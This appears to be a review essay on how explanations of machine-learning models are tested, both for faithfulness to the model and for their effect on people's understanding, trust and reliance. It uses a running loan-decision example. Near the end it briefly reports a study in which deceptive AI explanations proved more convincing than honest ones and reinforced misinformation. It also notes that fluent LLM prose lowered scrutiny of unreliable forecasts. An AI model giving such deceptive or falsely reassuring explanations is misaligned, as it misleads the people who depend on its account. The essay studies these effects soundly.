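The confirmation is essential because a cause in the data isn't necessarily a cause in the model. Someone could generate loan data in which missed payments lead to defaults, but if everyone with a missed payment lived in district P, the trained model might use the address instead. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by what influences the model, even if the model has learned the wrong thing. They built artificial pictures, tables and time series from which they could cleanly remove one component at a time, and measured how each removal changed the model's output.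 They compared nine widely used explanation methods with these measurements and found significant limitations.

Some causes can't appear in an ordinary attribution. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a red square to the corner of training pictures that contained sheep. The model learned to recognise sheep by the square and often labelled sheep without one as cows. A heat map of a mislabelled picture can't highlight the cause of the mistake, which is the missing square. The researchers found the cause by tracing which training pictures had influenced the answer.

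Even a method that finds every planted cause may miss subtler ones, since researchers tend to plant things that are easy to define.

### Convincing explanations of random networks

Another test replaces a model's learned weights with random numbers. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend on anything the model learned. When Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018, guided backpropagation, which highlights parts of an image, failed the test. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that wrongly cited the missed payment for the second lender could still pass if it gave a different explanation for a random formula.

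*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that convincing explanations of random networks are a widespread problem. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The researchers had tested so many spots that some appeared to respond by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this.

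The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the activity in each layer whether a film review was positive or negative. It did much better than guessing at every layer, but when they repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the real BERT was not significantly better at any layer. Beating chance is therefore not enough to show that BERT represents sentiment throughout. The words of a review already carry some information about its sentiment, and evidently enough of it survives a random network for a classifier to find.

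Other findings held up better. BERT's middle layers beat those of its random copies at identifying parts of speech, and another model's last layers beat those of its random copies at locating places on a map. So the comparison changes which results count as discoveries, without discrediting the method. It can also take little computation. If a trained network beats all of 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

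The paper itself calls this a low bar, because beating a random network doesn't show which of two explanations of a trained network is right. Its simplest example is a program that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. If you disable one part, the output stays the same, so the other seems to be the whole explanation. A preference for simple explanations can't decide between A and B. The decisive test is to force A to be 1 while the input is 0, which, like Ana's cleared record, is a state that never occurs naturally. The output then changes, so A matters, and the same test shows that B matters too.

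### When methods disagree

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 measures of explanation quality. Sun notes that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, which is why many people simply run several explanation methods and compare the results.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan for which a bankruptcy was a factor in favour of refusal according to one explanation and a factor against refusal according to another.

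The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For a model that sorted news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words. LIME and SHAP ranked image regions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

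*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found a milder disagreement in credit scoring. LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but the correlation between their rankings of those eight was only 0.43. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. A lender that reports only the main reason for a refusal could therefore give a different reason depending on which method it uses.

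Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, some of them academics, to choose between conflicting explanations. The most common reasons for their choices were that one method was newer or had better theory behind it (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME or SHAP suits data in tables (23%). Choosing by intuition favours the plausible explanation, so it would probably favour the missed payment over district P. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested measuring something such as fidelity. The paper's figure of 86% without a principled approach is only a rough indication because it comes from these 14 people.

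Sarpong and Commey think many of these disagreements aren't real, because the methods answer different questions. Ana's income counted against her, made no difference or counted in her favour depending on the reference case, and all three results were correct. Inputs that always occur together cause another kind of disagreement. One version of Shapley's method swaps in other people's values regardless of the rest of the file, and it assigns no contribution to missed payments in the second lender's model. Another version uses values only from people who match the known part of the file. It assigns equal contributions to missed payments and district P, because each can be inferred from the other.

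Before concluding that two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey would check that both explain the same output, use the same reference and treat missing inputs alike. They would then measure the estimation error. Some disagreements will remain. Martens and colleagues describe two SHAP runs on the same refusal that gave different sets of important inputs because the random seeds differed. The question was the same both times, so the difference is a fault in the estimate.

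### When methods agree

Schuster and Boge propose that people should trust an explanation only if different methods with the same goal produce it. They cite the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If LIME, SHAP and a heat map have different weaknesses and all give the same result, that result is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

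But methods may agree because they share a weakness. Two methods that consider only realistic applicants would both give missed payments half the credit in the second lender's model, and both would be wrong about what the formula uses. Developers can also produce agreement deliberately, by controlling the amount of disagreement while training a model, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). The resulting agreement may be genuine, since the training changes the model and not just its explanations, but it isn't the independent confirmation that Levins had in mind.

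Schuster and Boge recognise that methods can be wrong together, so they also require each method to give similar explanations for similar models and cases, and different explanations for different ones. This rules out heat maps that look the same for trained and random networks. For district P, the result depends on what makes two models similar. Schuster and Boge suggest that comparing outputs will usually be enough, though they allow that the comparison may sometimes have to consider how the models are built. The two loan models have identical outputs on the lender's data, so a method that correctly explained them differently would fail if only outputs were compared. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, and they leave the question of how often consistent explanations are correct to future experiments.

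Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation simpler than the model can be faithful for every input. They prefer to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. By that standard, the missed payment explains the second lender's score for everyone in its data, but not for anyone in district P with a clean record. If Ana's missed payment was a clerk's error, correcting it would put her in that group.

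## Checking what the person understood and did

An explanation can match the model exactly and still be misunderstood or fail to prevent a bad decision. Ana might hear "your missed payment took off a point" and conclude that nobody with a missed payment gets a loan, although Carla missed one and got a loan. The loan officer might read a faithful explanation of a bad recommendation and follow the recommendation anyway. Researchers therefore have to test people as well as models, and asking people whether they liked the explanation is a poor test.

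### Reasons with nothing in them

The most famous evidence that people will accept a very weak reason is an experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copier at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which the researchers called "placebic" information because it adds nothing, since everyone at a copier has to make copies. They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

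| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

Popular accounts tend to leave out the last column and conclude that "because" is a magic word. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), notes that the small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each. Across both favour sizes, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. Gelman considers the study too noisy to be useful.

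Valerie Folkes ran similar experiments for *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). Two of them, with 42 and 96 people, didn't reproduce the result. In another, people agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one that made the study famous.

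In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on software. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got real explanations, ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten got none. All ten people who got real explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, as did nine of those who got empty ones and two of those who got none. Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without them did.

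The empty explanations did have some content, though. One was that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The reason is bad, but the explanation still included a promise of the best result, and some participants said they had taken that into account. The groups were also too small for more than a description of the answers.

Other experiments found the opposite effect. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none.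 Perhaps people notice when an explanation is visibly wrong but find nothing to object to in an empty one. A letter telling Ana that she "did not meet our lending criteria" would be empty in this way, but she may well notice because she has more at stake than someone waiting for a photocopier.

### Feeling that you understand

People can also misjudge how much they have understood. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, and then to write down, step by step, how the devices worked. After trying, people lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, probably because people can easily check whether they know a capital. They may use a zipper thousands of times without ever having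 to check whether they know how it works.

Explanations of models can create a similar illusion. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cite a 2021 study by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which people, especially non-experts, overestimated what they had learned about a model from explanations of single predictions. They rated their understanding lower after taking a test. Ana could easily make this mistake. If the officer tells her that an income of 44 thousand would have got her the loan, she may feel that she now knows how the formula works. But she couldn't say what would happen to someone with that income, two missed payments and three years in the job. (They would score 3.0.)

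Shymanski and colleagues asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to claim an American state pension. After each practice problem, a third of them got a useful explanation, such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later". Another third got an empty one, such as that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits, and the rest got none. Then everyone solved new problems without help.

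People who received useful explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years after empty explanations and 2.9 after none. The advantage over empty explanations was clear, but the one over no explanation was less certain because it was statistically significant for the bonus people earned and not for the average error. Yet people were equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were useful or empty, and their satisfaction had almost no correlation with how well they did.

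*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with chess puzzles, which compared explanations like "This move is the most advantageous" with ones like "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Learners did better on tests after the second kind. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves in both experiments, so the results show what a good explanation can teach, not what XAI software usually produces.

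### Four different results

A claim that an explanation "worked" can mean at least four things. A lender could measure each of them as follows.

| Result | Question | A test in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Does the person like the explanation? | Ask Ana to rate it from 1 to 7 |
| Trust | Does the person believe the model is reliable? | Ask Ana or the officer how far they trust the formula's scores |
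| Understanding | Can the person predict the model on a new case? | Ask Ana whether someone with an income of 40 thousand, one missed payment and five years in the job would get a loan |
| Decision quality | Does the person accept right advice and reject wrong advice? | Give the officer old applications with known outcomes and some wrong recommendations, and count what she accepts |

The applicant in the third row scores exactly 4.0 and gets the loan. If Ana thinks a missed payment rules everyone out, she will answer no, and the officer will know what to correct. But she could guess right, so the officer should ask about several applicants.

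Researchers don't always keep these results apart. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, review 100 user studies and sort their measures of explainability into six groups. Trust is a common measure, and explanations seem to increase it. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. But whether more trust is good depends on the system. If a lender's formula deducts a point for Ana's district without her knowing, she would be better off trusting it less.

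Decision quality is about what people do with the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. People rely on a system appropriately if they can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. A trust questionnaire can't show whether they do, because someone may distrust a system but have to use it, or trust a fairly accurate system so much that they accept all its wrong advice.

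Even the number of correct decisions can be misleading. Suppose the officer gets recommendations on 100 applications, and 80 of the recommendations are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 82 |
| With explanations | 80 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 82 |

The officer makes 82 correct decisions with or without explanations, but with them she catches only two of the model's mistakes instead of six. If the model later gets worse and is right about only 60 applications in 100, and she still accepts right and wrong advice at the same rates, she will make 69 correct decisions without explanations and 64 with them.

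Understanding a model doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared a task in which people predicted an AI's answers about pictures of food with one in which people made their own decisions about the food with the AI's help. People's performance on the prediction task and their opinions of the explanations were poor guides to how much the explanations helped with decisions. In one picture, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. The explanation showed other pictures that the AI treated as similar, so people could spot the mistake by comparing them, but they didn't need to spot it to predict the AI's answer.

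### Following advice that comes with an explanation

In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, people judged whether reviews were positive and answered law school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the explanations made people accept more of the AI's wrong answers without improving the overall results. The paper also cites a study by Jesus and colleagues in which people were less accurate with LIME or SHAP explanations than with the raw data alone.

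People probably accept wrong AI advice that comes with an explanation partly because checking the explanation takes effort, and partly because the explanation makes the advice sound better supported. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the role of effort in 2023 by having an AI tell people which exit a maze led to. Some people also saw the AI's route marked on the maze. Those people accepted fewer wrong answers in hard mazes, where following a marked route is much easier than finding one, but not in easy mazes, where they could find the way themselves with little effort.

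*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) also reports a benefit in a task where people can easily check the AI's assessment if the explanation shows where the defect is supposed to be. Non-experts looked for defects in pictures of electronic products. They identified defects more precisely with an AI that explained its assessments than with one that didn't, and took no longer, at about 4.5 seconds per picture.

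By this reasoning, an explanation should help the loan officer catch some mistakes more than others. If it cites a missed payment, she can compare the file with the bank's records in a minute or two. But she can't quickly check whether a missed payment should lower the score by a full point, so there the explanation may only make the formula more persuasive.

Evidence from medicine is scarcer, and some of it comes from written cases instead of real patients. In a randomised experiment reported by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when heat maps showed what the model had responded to. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1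 with heat maps. The heat maps could have revealed the bias, but the small improvement with them was not statistically significant. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone's health improved.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, also find little benefit. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer and colleagues, 2022), an early one, covered nine articles. It found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no help, but no better than with AI advice without explanations.

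*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 27 articles. The comparison with unexplained advice alone includes 7,706 participants. Haag measures effects in standard deviations of people's performance, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium by the convention described in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024).

| Comparison | Average effect |
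|---|---|
| Explained AI advice against no help | 0.52 |
| Explained AI advice against unexplained AI advice | 0.09 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| The same, in studies with some risk of bias | 0.11 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

If people's scores on a task have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, AI advice with explanations adds about five points, and the explanations account for roughly one of those points. Even that may be an overestimate, because in the most reliable studies the benefit of explanations was too small to distinguish from zero. The average effect was −0.02 for counterfactual explanations and 0.11 for feature attributions, but the differences between types of explanation weren't statistically significant.

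An average can hide large differences, however. In the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, all of which measured appropriate reliance directly, some methods improved it, some made it worse, and others had no clear effect. Most of the studies tested novices, so they provide little evidence about experienced loan officers. Haag also excluded studies that gave people explanations after a task to help them learn for the next one, which is how Shymanski and colleagues used them.

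### Fluent explanations from language models

Language models can make any recommendation sound well supported, including a wrong one. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen and colleagues tested whether explanations written by language models help readers. A simple model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and language models turned its SHAP values into prose. The prose didn't help readers estimate how far off each forecast was. They chose the right error category for 42% of forecasts when they had the SHAP values and performance figures, and for 39% when they also had the prose. Across the experiments, adding text raised readers' confidence, and a control with empty text suggested that the content made little difference. In another experiment, the researchers gave the forecasting model abnormal inputs, and the prose made readers less likely to flag its forecasts as unreliable.

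But these readers were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations. Both models are well out of date. The results are therefore weak evidence about people, though they are a cause for concern if a lender plans to have one model review another's recommendations.

Experiments with people give some support to the concern. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations can also strengthen belief in misinformation.

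In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) looked at what people do when they can easily check an explanation. They showed 208 people claims that a language model had judged true or false. Participants could open two documents on which the model had based its verdict, and then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. Participants rated the documents as the most useful source with or without an explanation, but they used them less when they had an explanation, unless it seemed inadequate or flawed. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents.

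So a fluent explanation can partly replace checking, even when checking takes one click. The layout still seems to matter. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues mention, people had to follow links to outside sources and did so only 22–28% of the time. In Warren and colleagues' own five-person pilot, some participants became so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI. The researchers then added a time limit and asked people to judge the AI's verdict rather than the claim, so the main experiment may understate how much people use evidence when they are free to.

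A lender could apply this by showing the officer the payment record next to any explanation that mentions a missed payment.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this and similar techniques cognitive forcing. The officer would have to read Ana's file and enter her own decision before the screen showed the formula's recommendation. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing people explanations. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A lender that chose its software by staff satisfaction would therefore probably pick a design that was less effective at reducing it.

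Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with several steps, typically asking people for their own answer and then letting them revise it after seeing the advice. This lets researchers see whether the advice changed anyone's mind, but it is also a form of cognitive forcing. People who see the advice immediately, as many do at work, may rely on it more than the participants did.

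Miller proposes a bigger change, which he calls evaluative AI. The software would show evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one and explaining it. If the officer thought Ana would repay, the software could show the repayment records of people with similar incomes and time in their jobs. It would also show how often people defaulted after one missed payment. The officer could then ask for evidence for and against Ana defaulting. Without a recommendation to accept or reject, the officer would have to weigh the evidence herself.

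Warren and colleagues' results are encouraging for this idea, since people wanted evidence and used it. But their system still gave a verdict, so they didn't test Miller's proposal. Weighing several possibilities also takes time, and the officer may have hundreds of applications to process. If the software selects the evidence badly, it can still mislead her, even without making a recommendation. Ana would also still need an explanation of the decision. The officer would have made it herself, so Ana would be relying on the officer's account of her own reasons.

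### Certificates instead of explanations

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue against trying to explain complex models to the people who use them. They propose that qualified experts test AI systems against real outcomes and certify those that perform well, so that people could rely on a system because of its record, without understanding how it works. The proposal would replace only explanations added to an opaque model afterwards, mainly to build users' trust. It would keep simple models that people can read, and technical analysis for developers.

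The small effects in the meta-analyses support this position. If explanations hardly improve decisions, a lender might do more good by spending the money on testing the model. Afroogh and colleagues also argue, like Rudin, that a completely faithful explanation would leave no black box to explain, so any explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or not known to be faithful.

This argument works against a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, but not against a counterfactual explanation of a single decision, which the lender can check by rerunning the model.

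Afroogh and colleagues also cite a study by Hoffman of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that most gave shallow explanations. The most helpful explanations, which adapted to people and let them interact with the system, were the least used. These findings support improving explanations as much as abandoning them.

Defenders of explanation reply that people like Ana are owed more than reliability. Suppose experts certify that a lender's model makes the right decision for 95% of applicants. It will still be wrong for 500 out of 10,000 people, and Ana can't learn from the certificate whether she is one of them. Martens and colleagues stress that when people can trace an output back through the system, those it affects can examine the data and methods behind it as well as the result. Vredenburgh's argument that people need explanations to stand up for their own interests also applies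 to accurate models, and the law already gives many applicants a right to an explanation.

The experiments on advice don't settle this disagreement, because they mostly test people in the officer's position, who are deciding whether to accept a recommendation. Ana is deciding whether to dispute the refusal, improve her finances or try another lender. An explanation that is useless to the officer could still help her notice that a clerk had recorded a payment wrongly. A lender can use a certified model and also explain to Ana what the model did with her file.

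But the defenders' reply shows only what Ana is owed, and the explanation she gets may not provide it. Researchers could test this by adapting the measure of appropriate reliance. They could ask volunteers to play refused applicants, put errors in some of their files, and compare how often people contested the mistaken refusals and the correct ones. A good explanation would increase the difference between the two rates. An explanation that persuaded everyone to accept the refusal would fail this test, even if it got excellent satisfaction ratings.
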